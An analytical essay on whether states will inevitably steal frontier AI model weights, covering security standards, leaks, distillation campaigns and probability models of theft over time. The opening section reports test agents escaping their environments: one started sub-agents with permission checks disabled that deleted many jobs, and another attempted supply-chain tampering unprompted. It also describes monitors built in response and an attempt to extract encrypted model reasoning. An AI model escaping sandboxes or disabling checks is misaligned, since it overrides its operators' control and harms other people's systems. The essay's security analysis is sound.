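Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. When that layer failed, nothing else reliably stopped the agents. RAND's higher levels call for independent layers to protect the weights, and Anthropic may well guard its weights more carefully than a test environment. But the company had not applied this basic principle of security in an environment where it was running unusually dangerous software.

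The August Risk Report describes an incident at Anthropic. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's automated monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the new agents, so the company learned of the incident only from the damage. Copying files deletes nothing, so a theft might not be discovered this way.

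#### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic began most of its recent hardening before the July incidents. In early April, its security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because the new Mythos models were capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its normal work, and most had done so by early summer.

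The company reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights. It also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, which suggests that at least some of them had not done so before. These changes leave a thief with fewer accounts to take over and fewer ways to get the weights out.

After the July incidents, Anthropic mainly changed how it tests and trains its models. It paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models until it had new safeguards, and for several weeks it paused the riskier environments in which it trains models by trial and error. It built an automated monitor that blocks an agent's attempts to escape from a test and alerts a human. It moved its high-risk internal hacking tests into more strongly isolated sandboxes, and it now asks outside testers to keep agents off the internet by default and check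 the isolation before each evaluation. It extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents. These steps should make agents less likely to break into someone else's network, but most would do little to stop a bribed engineer from stealing weights.

#### Why the incidents are not evidence of state theft

In all of these cases, the intruder was a model running in a test, and no state directed it. The agents went from the test environment into other people's systems, and none of the accounts describes weights leaving a laboratory. In such tests, the outside organisation's environment normally connects to the model through an API while the weights stay on the developer's servers, so an agent that escapes from such an environment doesn't take its own weights with it.

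Anthropic concluded that its internal security had not contributed to the incidents of 30 July. That is plausible, since the test environment belonged to someone else and was already open to the internet. But the company was assessing itself, and the independent review it was planning with METR had not been published by the end of August.

The incidents do bear on how easy a future theft might be. Tampering with suppliers' code is one of the routes that RAND's experts rated most feasible for states, and an agent has now attempted it without being instructed to. A thief could use similar agents to make more attempts at lower cost. Anthropic now counts the escape of its own models from its systems as a security risk, along with outsiders using AI models to break in.

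### How strong is the case for current weakness?

A company's published policies describe the safeguards it intends to have, which may differ from what it does. In May 2025, Anthropic began to release models with filters meant to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that until April 2026 the filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the log of what they would have caught, which helps explain why nobody noticed for eleven months. The gap did not involve weight security, but it shows that a company can sincerely describe a safeguard that is not working everywhere.

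Public evidence may also understate how well laboratories protect their weights. Laboratories have good reasons to keep their best defences secret, and a study of public documents cannot count measures that outsiders don't know about. An attacker that a laboratory considers "out of scope" may still fail. Anthropic does not promise to stop a state that targets it, but its bandwidth caps and two-person approval can still hinder such an attack.

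How strongly the evidence supports the current-weakness version therefore depends on what share of top-priority state operations a sufficient defence must stop. If it must stop more than half, today's laboratories probably fall short, but nobody has measured how many they stop. If it must stop nine in ten, the case is much stronger. Anthropic is the best-documented laboratory, and its security standard excludes attacks by its most privileged employees and by states that specifically target it. It would be surprising if defences designed for criminals stopped 90 percent of billion-dollar operations. The evidence about OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI is thinner and mostly concerns what they have written down. For those four, the conclusion rests largely on Anthropic's statement about the industry and on RAND's view of how hard SL5 is to reach.

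A realistic test would help, but private testers cannot easily provide one. In a February 2024 talk, Jeffrey Ladish pointed out that states have better hackers than the best commercial testers and can do things that are illegal for a tester, such as placing spies on the staff or compromising a supplier's software. Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022 and runs Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, concluded that only people with a state's offensive skills could tell a laboratory whether it had reached SL5.

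### Being weak now and being weak for good

In his talk, Ladish accepted the current-weakness version of the claim but rejected the impossibility version. He said that AI companies were not on track to secure their weights, and guessed that most were between SL2 and SL3. Yet he called the problem one of the most tractable in AI safety, because he did not think it required solving any "new fundamental problems in science".

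He still expected that protecting weights would require "some novel R&D", such as chips designed for the purpose, and cited RAND's suggestion that the research might take as long as five years. He guessed that full protection would cost about a third of an AI company's budget, and thought that SL5 was very unlikely without heavy government involvement. He therefore came close to the infeasibility version for companies acting alone, though he denied that protection was impossible in principle. His figures are guesses from early 2024, so his estimate of SL2 to SL3 is not a reliable description of the laboratories today.

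Even proof that every laboratory is weak today would not show how well a laboratory could protect its weights, because the weakness could come from neglect or from the lack of a feasible better defence. Anthropic's work in the spring of 2026 is more informative. After changing its priorities, the company cut standing access to the weights and blocked outgoing traffic by default within a few months. Both are well-known precautions, so some of its earlier weakness came from its priorities rather than from technical limits.

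The remaining gap may be harder to close. In May 2025, Anthropic wrote that its required safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". These included ASL-4 security against states, which it had not yet specified. Less than a year later, it stopped promising to reach that level on its own. The controls it added in 2026 are also among the easier ones. It can change a network setting in an afternoon, but it would need years to get chips with new security features, and engineering cannot give it a government's powers to investigate its staff.

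## Has any state been shown to have stolen frontier weights?

As of late November 2026, nobody had publicly shown that a state had stolen the weights of a frontier model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there were no confirmed and publicly documented thefts of model weights by anyone as of December 2025. Since then, American agencies have accused Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale, and hackers have broken into a company that hosts other firms' models, but neither has been confirmed as a state theft of frontier weights.

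The developers may know more than they have published. On 30 September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every attempt they knew of, by China or any other hostile actor, to get illegal access to their weights. He also asked what they do to prevent such theft. Reuters, which saw the letters, reported that neither the companies nor the Chinese embassy in Washington had immediately replied (Alper, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*). No answer from any of the five companies had become public by late November.

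Alper also wrote that there were few known cases of malicious actors stealing weights. "Few" is less precise than "no confirmed" cases and may include leaks that nobody has traced to a state.

### What was taken, and by whom

People who call theft inevitable usually cite some of the incidents below. Each supports at most the current-weakness version of the claim, because each was a breach of one organisation's ordinary defences at one time.

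| Incident | What got out | Who was responsible | Support for the current-weakness version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Weights that Meta had shared with researchers | Unknown; no state shown | Weak |
| A Mistral model, 2024 | Compressed weights of an older model | A customer's employee, according to Mistral | Weak |
| Google trade secrets, 2022–23 | Documents about chips and software | Linwei Ding, a Google engineer | Moderate, for insiders |
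| Intrusions into email and staff messages, 2023–26 | Messages and internal discussions | State hackers in some cases, others elsewhere | Weak |
| Fireworks AI, October 2026 | Customer data and some unfinished models | Unidentified hackers | Moderate, for companies that host models |
| Distillation campaigns since late 2024 | Models' answers | Chinese companies, according to US agencies | None directly |

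#### Leaked weights

The two leaks in the table are the clearest cases of a developer losing control of its weights. In early 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access, and within about a week someone had posted a copy online for anyone to download. In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral appeared on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked it.

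In both cases the developer had already given copies to outsiders, so the leaks are poor evidence about how hard it is to break into a laboratory that hasn't shared its weights. Neither model was the best of its time. But the leaks do suggest that a state can get weights without stealing them, because once a copy is online, an intelligence service can download it like anyone else without the developer knowing.

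#### Documents and messages

The case of Linwei Ding provides the closest public link between an AI laboratory's secrets and a foreign government. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors showed that he had copied thousands of pages of confidential material to a personal account over about a year. The material described the chips and software Google uses to train and run large AI models, but the charges did not involve model weights.

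Under American law, economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, but not that the government asked for it. The verdict is therefore evidence of what Ding intended or knew, and little evidence of whether China ran an operation against Google. It does show that a trusted employee could take secrets from one of the world's most experienced technology companies for months. But a limit on outbound data tight enough to stop a frontier model would still have let Ding's files through, so his success does not show that he could have taken a model.

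Other intruders have read AI companies' messages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. Microsoft has blamed such intrusions on hackers linked to China in 2023 and to Russia in 2024, so state hackers have reached a major AI company. *AI #192*, by thezvi, reports that in October 2026 security testers got into Anthropic's account on Slack, the messaging service its staff use, by exploiting flaws in other companies' products. Messages can contain passwords, details of the network and the names of employees worth bribing, so reading them may help a thief attack the weights later. None of the public accounts of these intrusions describes such an attack.

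#### A host with unfinished models

The 2026 incident that came closest to weight theft was at Fireworks AI, a start-up that runs models for more than 10,000 customers. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, citing Bloomberg, describes two breaches. In the first, disclosed in early October, hackers used the company's internal credentials to enter customers' accounts. The investigation found that in some cases they accessed confidential data and partially created AI models. In the second, on 24 October, somebody broke into an outside cloud provider that hosts Fireworks AI's servers and accessed tens of thousands of files.

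A partially created model presumably includes weights, though perhaps only those of a small model that a customer was adapting. Fireworks AI is not a frontier developer, and nobody has publicly identified the hackers behind the second breach. But both breaches bypassed the customers' own security by going through a supplier. A frontier developer that rents computers from many providers has the same problem, because a thief can choose the provider with the weakest protection.

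### The distillation campaigns

Most recent accusations that China is "stealing" American models are about distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The fullest official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, an advisory that the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published in September 2026. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests, starting in late 2024 or earlier.

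The companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. They also sent requests through cloud providers, resellers and "transfer stations", grey-market proxies that help customers get around regional restrictions. If an AI lab blocked one route, the requests automatically moved to another. According to the agencies, distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy and makes training a frontier model much faster and cheaper.

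Some details in the advisory are doubtful. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled American models, including GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after R1 first appeared. The dates may be approximate, or the names R1 and V3 may cover later versions. Even if this is a mistake, it doesn't undermine the general accusation, because Anthropic and OpenAI have reported similar campaigns from their own records.

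The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed seven laboratories, one more than the agencies named. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports Anthropic's claim that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period.

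OpenAI reported that in July 2026, more than 4,000 users sent about 16,000 requests designed to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which a model writes before it answers. OpenAI sends this reasoning to the customer's software in encrypted form, and the software sends it back with the next request. One method was to take the encrypted reasoning from one conversation and ask a model in another conversation to decrypt it. OpenAI linked people associated with Moonshot to the campaign, but was not sure that all the users were working together or that the extraction had always succeeded. It said that nobody had broken the encryption or compromised a database. Even if every request had worked, the users would have obtained only hidden reasoning, not weights.

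#### Was the Chinese government involved?

The agencies wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". In American intelligence writing, "likely" conventionally means a probability of roughly 55 to 80 percent. Awareness is a much weaker charge than direction, because a government may know what its companies are doing and tolerate it without planning or paying for it. The advisory therefore does not accuse the Chinese state of stealing weights, or even of running the distillation campaigns.

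In November, a joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China found that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". None of the investigation's five main findings is about stolen weights.

The Chinese company Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI president Greg Brockman thought it was too soon to judge whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. The agencies later asserted that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. According to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026), China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. The warning responded to possible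 sanctions and did not address whether the accusation was true.

#### Is distillation theft?

There is also a legal argument that distillation is not model theft. The customer asks questions and receives answers, which is what the developer sells, and the developer still has the only copy of its weights. A customer who uses the answers to train a rival model when the developer's terms forbid it has broken a contract. In April 2026, The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* described unauthorised distillation of a leading model as a violation of the companies' terms of use. The agencies likewise say that the Chinese companies violated those terms.

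The House select committee on China called on Congress to have the Commerce Department "treat model extraction as industrial espionage", and recommended referring cases to the Justice Department for possible prosecution. Congress would have less reason to do this if the law already clearly treated distillation that way. However, a company that opens thousands of fraudulent accounts or extracts reasoning that the developer has encrypted may be doing more than breaking a contract, and prosecutors could try to charge it with fraud or theft of trade secrets.

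For the inevitability claim, the vocabulary of that argument matters more than its outcome. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act is a bill to sanction companies that use "improper query-and-copy techniques". Somebody who reads only the title could easily take it as evidence that China has the weights.

#### Two ways to read the heavy use of distillation

If the agencies are right that Chinese companies depend on distillation, one explanation is that the companies would prefer the weights but cannot get them. With a copy of Claude on its own machines, Moonshot would not need thousands of false accounts and could read the model's hidden reasoning directly. If so, the campaigns are evidence against the current-weakness version, since determined rivals are settling for distillation.

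Another explanation is that distillation is good enough and much cheaper. A company can start with a few subscriptions, stop whenever it likes and risk little more than losing its accounts. Stealing weights might require a large intelligence operation, and the thief would then need enough chips to run the model. If so, few people have seriously tried to take the weights, and the campaigns are almost no evidence of how well the laboratories protect them.

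The second explanation fits the accused companies better, because they have products to sell. The inevitability claim concerns a top-tier state, whose intelligence service may want a model for hacking or secret research and may not care that distillation is cheaper. The service might also withhold a stolen copy from the country's companies to avoid revealing the theft. The campaigns are therefore modest evidence that these six companies lack the weights, and weaker evidence that the Chinese state lacks them.

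The data Khanna requested could help separate the two explanations. The first would look more likely if developers reported many serious attempts to steal their weights and no losses, and the second would if they reported hardly any attempts. The data would still be incomplete, because developers can only report the attempts they noticed.

### What does silence prove?

A state could already have frontier weights without the public knowing, because the developer may have missed the theft or noticed it and kept quiet. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details from staff discussions about its technology. OpenAI had told its employees and board but not the public or the FBI, so outsiders learned of the intrusion only after more than a year. The hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds its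 models, and OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

A government may also ask a company to keep a breach quiet. American rules allow a listed company to delay reporting a serious breach if the Attorney General decides that disclosure would endanger national security or public safety. The House committees' report has a classified annex, and its findings drew partly on classified briefings, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The committees were investigating American businesses' use of Chinese models, so there is no particular reason to think the annex describes a theft of weights. But Congress evidently has information about Chinese AI that the public cannot check.

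Companies can also have a legal reason to disclose a theft. On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), an application to sell shares to the public. Investors can sue a company that leaves important facts out of such a filing, and few facts would matter more to them than a foreign state's theft of its best model. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned of state-backed hackers, employees under pressure to share secrets, and people who might seek jobs under false identities. CBS News presents these as threats and reports no theft.

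Anthropic also disclosed that it had delayed the first stage of training a new frontier model by more than a month. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), it wanted to strengthen its protection against the theft of weights and other intellectual property. The reported reason was precautionary, so the delay isn't evidence that a theft had occurred. It is more relevant to the infeasibility version, because Anthropic postponed training to improve weight security even though, as it warned investors, such pauses could delay revenue and let competitors get ahead. The delay was far shorter than the years that Karnofsky feared a full defence might take.

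#### A worked example

How far the silence should move someone depends on how likely a successful theft is to become public. Let *h* be the probability that a person gives to "a state has already stolen frontier weights" before considering the silence. Let *d* be the probability that such a theft, if it had happened, would be public by now. If there was a theft, the chance of hearing nothing is 1 − *d*. If there was none, the chance of hearing nothing is 1, ignoring false reports. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a theft given the silence is

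*h*(1 − *d*) / (*h*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *h*).

Suppose a person starts with a 50 percent estimate that a theft has succeeded, and thinks that 20 percent of successful thefts would become public. If none has become public, her estimate falls only to 0.4 / 0.9, or 44 percent. If she thinks that 80 percent would become public, it falls to 0.1 / 0.6, or 17 percent. The table repeats the calculation for two other starting points. All the numbers are invented.

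| Probability of a past theft before considering the silence | After, if 20% of thefts become public | After, if 80% become public |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 2% |
| 50% | 44% | 17% |
| 90% | 88% | 64% |

Even under the more generous assumption, someone who began nearly certain that a theft had occurred should still think it more likely than not. Two people can therefore reasonably draw different conclusions from the same lack of public evidence if they started with different beliefs or disagree about how likely a theft is to stay secret.

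An 80 percent chance that a theft would become public is hard to defend if the thief is a top-tier state. If a theft could become public only after the developer noticed it, developers would have to notice about 90 percent of thefts, and about 90 percent of those would have to become public. If developers noticed half and 40 percent of those became public, the chance would be 20 percent, which seems closer to the truth for an operation designed to stay hidden. Defectors and leaks from the thief's own government would raise it somewhat. A recent theft is also less likely to be public than an old one, so the lack of public reports is stronger evidence that no theft happened in 2023 than that none happened in the autumn of 2026.

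The absence of publicly known thefts is stronger evidence against routine theft by states than against a single well-hidden operation. If each theft independently has a 20 percent chance of becoming public, the chance that five all stay secret is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. If each has an 80 percent chance of becoming public, the chance that all five stay secret is about 1 in 3,000.

The calculation is about whether a theft has happened, so it bears most directly on the eventual-theft version. It cannot separate the chance that a state makes a top-priority attempt from the chance that the attempt succeeds. If the silence lowers someone's estimate of past theft from 50 to 44 percent, she could conclude either that the defences are slightly better than she thought or that states have been slightly less interested.

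## Does enough time make theft certain?

Around the end of 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in an online discussion that a laboratory whose models sped up AI research tenfold would need "state-proof" security for its weights. A commenter called jbash, who had once worked in formal security, replied that no such thing existed. Greenblatt explained that he meant security that would give a top-priority Chinese effort to steal the weights an 80 to 90 percent chance of failing over two years, which he took to be roughly what RAND means by SL5.

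jbash first took "top priority" to mean one of the Chinese state's three highest priorities, on a level with its own survival. Greenblatt meant one of the three most important cyberattacks of the year, an OC5 operation in RAND's terms. jbash accepted the correction but still did not think it "reasonable to expect to protect a file that's in use" against such an operation for two years.

Greenblatt wants the chance of theft to stay below 10 to 20 percent for two years, and jbash doubts that anyone can achieve that. Neither claims that theft is certain. jbash gave no figure, but suppose the chance of theft over two years were 50 percent. If the risk were spread evenly over that time, the chance of theft in the first six months would be about 16 percent. Weights that couldn't meet Greenblatt's target for two years could therefore meet it for six months, and Greenblatt and jbash might agree about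 a model that needed protection only that long.

### How yearly risks add up

To extend a two-year figure to longer periods, we need the hazard, the chance that theft happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If the hazard is *h* in both years, the chance of no theft in two years is (1 − *h*)². An 80 percent chance of no theft in two years therefore means a yearly hazard of about 11 percent, and a 90 percent chance means about 5 percent.

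If the hazard then stays the same, the probability of theft within ten years is 67 percent (1 − 0.8⁵) at Greenblatt's lower standard and 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵) at his higher one. Over fifty years, these probabilities rise to more than 99 percent and about 93 percent. People who say that a state will succeed "given enough time" are usually relying on this calculation, explicitly or implicitly.

The calculation assumes that the hazard never falls. In general, if the hazards in successive years are *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, the chance of no theft in *n* years is

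(1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) … (1 − *h*ₙ).

Suppose the hazard starts at 10 percent and halves every year. The probability of theft can't exceed the sum of the yearly hazards, and 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … comes to only 20 percent. The actual probability over unlimited time is about 19 percent, nearly all of it from the first five years, so a state that never stopped trying would still probably fail.

As long as no single year is certain to bring a theft, theft becomes certain over time only if the yearly hazards add up without limit. Any constant hazard above zero meets this condition. Whether a falling hazard meets it depends on how fast it falls. If the hazard starts at 10 percent and drops to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of that in the following years, the sum grows without limit and theft is eventually certain. But the sum grows so slowly that the probability of theft would take more than five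 hundred years to reach 50 percent.

| How the yearly hazard changes | Theft within 2 years | Theft within 10 years | Theft over unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 5.1% | 10% | 41% | Certain |
| Stays at 10.6% | 20% | 67% | Certain |
| Starts at 5% and rises by a quarter each year | 11% | 85% | Certain |
| Starts at 10%, then 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on | 14.5% | 26% | Certain |
| Starts at 10% and halves each year | 14.5% | 19% | 19% |

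Someone who believes theft is certain can reply that no defence removes every disloyal employee or undiscovered flaw, so the hazard might fall to 1 percent a year and stay there. Theft would then be certain eventually, but the chance of it happening within a decade would be less than 10 percent. A forecast of eventual theft would therefore be nearly useless to anyone planning for the next ten years.

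Greenblatt's figures also apply only while the attack is under way. If a state ran a top-priority operation in only three years out of ten, an 11 percent chance of theft in each of those years would give about a 28 percent chance over the decade, instead of 67 percent.

Uncertainty about the yearly hazard also lowers the long-run probability of theft. Suppose the hazard is equally likely to be 20 percent or 1 percent. The probability of theft is then 10.5 percent in the first year and 49 percent within ten years. A constant hazard of 10.5 percent would give 67 percent. The figures differ because when no theft happens early, the defence is usually good.

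### What moves the hazard

#### Better defences

New defences can lower the hazard suddenly. Suppose the hazard is 10.6 percent a year for the three years it takes to finish an SL5 system, and 1 percent a year once the system is working. The probability of theft over ten years is then about 33 percent, with 28 points coming from the first three years and only about 5 from the remaining seven.

The hazard can also rise while the defence stays the same. After a year inside a company's network, an intelligence service knows the network better and may have recruited someone on the staff. A chip that resists every known attack in 2028 may have a flaw that someone discovers in 2031. A laboratory therefore has to keep improving its defences just to hold the hazard steady, and improve them faster to reduce it.

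#### AI in attack and defence

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete without help, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, uses the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, which amounts to almost sixfold growth a year. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did better than either trend predicted.

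AISI also lets models attack simulated company networks. One, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps to complete. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. No model had completed both before.

These results are good evidence that AI can now do a large part of a hacker's work, but they do not show how much the hazard has risen for a well-defended laboratory. The simulated networks were small, nobody was defending them, and AISI gave the models their initial access. AISI cautions that its evidence does not show how these abilities would translate to defended, real-world systems. Task length also has no simple conversion into hazard. A hazard of 10 percent, for example, cannot grow sixfold two years running, because it would pass 100 percent.

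Keeping the best American models from foreign hackers may delay those hackers by only a few months. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model anyone can download, completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. GPT-6 Astra had completed 9 of 10 in a different test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems.

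Defenders have the same tools. In testing, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

States can no longer use a flaw once it is repaired. Repairs could hurt top-tier states more than other attackers, because their stocks of zero-days are valuable only while nobody else finds the same flaws. RAND's older figure of five years between one discovery and the next may already be too long. But publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it, and they can use it against anyone who has not yet installed the repair. If AI uncovers flaws much faster than people did, even a careful security team may fall behind on repairs.

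Comparing these numbers does not show which side gains. AISI counts attacks completed in simulations, and the Firefox figure counts flaws found in one real program. The hazard depends on whether laboratories repair flaws faster than a state can exploit them, and neither figure measures that. Finding flaws is also only part of stealing weights. Excellent attack code does not make a bribed engineer more willing to carry out a disk, and it cannot speed up copying through a working egress limit.

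AI may help weaker attackers the most. A top-tier state already has about a thousand skilled people for an OC5 operation, so it gains less from extra skill than a gang of ten does. More groups could then attempt operations that only large agencies can run today, which would raise the chance that somebody steals frontier weights, even if the strongest state's own chance hardly changed.

#### More copies and sites

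Every additional place that holds a copy of the weights gives a thief another target. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 as available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly from Anthropic. If each of four locations independently had a 2 percent chance of theft each year, the yearly chance of at least one theft would be about 8 percent. With ten locations it would be about 18 percent. Real locations are not independent. They may share software, and a thief has to divide his effort among them, so the true totals would probably be lower.

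Restricting who may use a model does not necessarily reduce the number of copies. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has vetted, but TecAdmin describes it as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. A thief who took the weights of Fable 5.2, which is widely available, might therefore have most of Mythos 5.2. Anthropic has also said it will not retire Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027, so it will have to guard copies on working servers for at least a year after release.

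#### A state's changing priorities

Greenblatt thought laboratories might need security stronger than SL5 soon after AI research speeds up tenfold, because a state might then make an unprecedented effort to steal the weights. If he is right, the hazard will rise with the model's abilities, even with the same defences.

Some recent evidence suggests that China's interest is growing. Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China’s Nation-State Hacking Operations* cites Google research, published in September 2026, that found Chinese hackers targeting proprietary AI research and models. They targeted AI laboratories, as well as government, military, healthcare and media organisations that use AI. The security firm Proofpoint found that a group aligned with China had been trying since at least April 2025 to steal the passwords of AI policy specialists at American think tanks, universities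 and law firms. These campaigns make attempts to steal weights more likely, but a broad search for AI secrets differs from a top-priority operation against one laboratory.

China has also begun to guard its own models. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that its commerce ministry has drafted an export ban on AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure. An analyst they quote thinks Beijing increasingly sees its models' hacking abilities as strategic assets. If so, it probably sees its rivals' models the same way.

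Other changes reduce the incentive to steal. The better China's own models get, the less it gains from stealing a foreign one. Distillation also gives Chinese companies a cheaper way to narrow the gap.

China's shortage of computing power could strengthen or weaken its motive to steal weights. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. A country without enough chips for the largest training runs has more reason to steal the resulting model. But a stolen model that automates AI research would still need chips to run experiments. In another discussion, Greenblatt called computing power for experiments one of the main drivers of progress in algorithms, perhaps the main one. A thief with few chips would then gain less from the model than its developer does.

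### How long the weights stay valuable

Theft in the distant future matters little if the stolen model is obsolete by then. One measure of how fast models become obsolete is how long each stays ahead of all others. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many tests, GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times after GPT-4 lost it in early 2024, and that a typical model led for about seven weeks.

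The leads are also narrow. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that when GPT-6 Astra led with 166 points, Claude Fable 5.1 had 164. Epoch AI estimates that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a two-point lead amounts to less than two months of progress. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that newer versions of both models had overtaken them by November.

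However, a state can profit from stealing any model better than what it could get without stealing. For China, the alternative is its own companies' models, which have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Countries without strong AI companies can use the best models that anyone may download, which have been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January 2026, by another Epoch AI estimate. That estimate also puts the gap at 8 points, which would take almost seven months to close at 14 points a year, so four months may be a slight underestimate.

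If China stole a model on the day of its release, the copy would therefore typically stay ahead of China's own models for about half a year. The advantage would last longer if China stole the model before release, while the developer was using it internally.

Stolen weights remain useful for some purposes after better models appear. A thief could study the copy to find requests that defeat the model's safeguards, then use them against the original for as long as customers rely on it. A model that could help design a weapon also remains dangerous, although a state gains nothing by stealing it once a free model offers the same help.

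The short useful life of stolen weights is less reassuring when AI research is automated, because a short lead might matter most there. If a model greatly speeds up work on its successor, a thief who has it for three months could use it to build a better one, and would still benefit after the stolen model became outdated.

### One day, or while it leads

"Some frontier weights will be stolen one day" and "the best model will be stolen while it leads" have very different probabilities. The table applies the two hazards from Greenblatt's standard and assumes that a top-priority operation is always under way and that the risk is the same every week.

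| Forecast | Yearly hazard of 5.1% | Yearly hazard of 10.6% |
|---|---|---|
| A particular model is stolen during a seven-week lead | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| A particular model is stolen within seven months of release | 3% | 6% |
| Some model is stolen while it leads, within ten years | 41% | 67% |

The probability in the last row is high because each new model gives the thief a new target. In ten years there would be about 74 seven-week leads. A 1.5 percent chance of theft during each one gives a 67 percent chance of at least one theft, the same as if one model had led for the whole decade. Frequent changes of lead therefore protect any particular model much better than they protect the whole series.

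The broader forecast, that some frontier weights will be stolen one day, is even more likely to come true, because it also covers models that never led and models that had fallen behind by the time of the theft.

The last row also assumes that the thief can move from one leading model to the next without losing time. This is realistic if the same company makes both models and he already has a way in. An intruder who stays hidden in a developer's systems could copy each new model as it appeared, perhaps even before its release. If a different company makes the new leading model, the thief may have to start again, and seven weeks is very little time to recruit an employee or get past several layers of defence.

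A state could avoid this delay by running operations against all the leading companies at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new flagship models within ten days in November 2026, so the state would need at least three operations, each of a size that even the most capable states can run only a handful of times. A state that could run only one would get the best model only when its chosen company was ahead. If that company led a third of the time, the state would have about a 31 percent chance of taking a leading model within ten years, given a yearly hazard of 10.6 percent.

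## Which version does each practical conclusion need?

People usually say "they will steal it anyway" to argue for something else, such as not racing China or not paying for better security. These arguments rest on very different premises, and some don't require theft to be inevitable. The table gives the weakest version of the claim that would support each conclusion.

| Conclusion | Weakest version that supports it | What else must be true |
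|---|---|---|
| Racing China gains nothing | Eventual theft, by China, early in the lead | China has the chips to use what it takes |
| Money spent on weight security is wasted | Impossibility, in its strong form | Delaying theft or making it more expensive is worth nothing |
| Developers should plan for the aftermath of theft | None; a substantial chance of theft is enough | A plan would reduce the harm |
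| They should do so instead of trying to prevent theft | Infeasibility, in a form as strong as near-certain theft | Delay is worth nothing, or the plan removes nearly all the harm |
| Governments must help or take over | Infeasibility true and impossibility false | Protection is worth the public cost |
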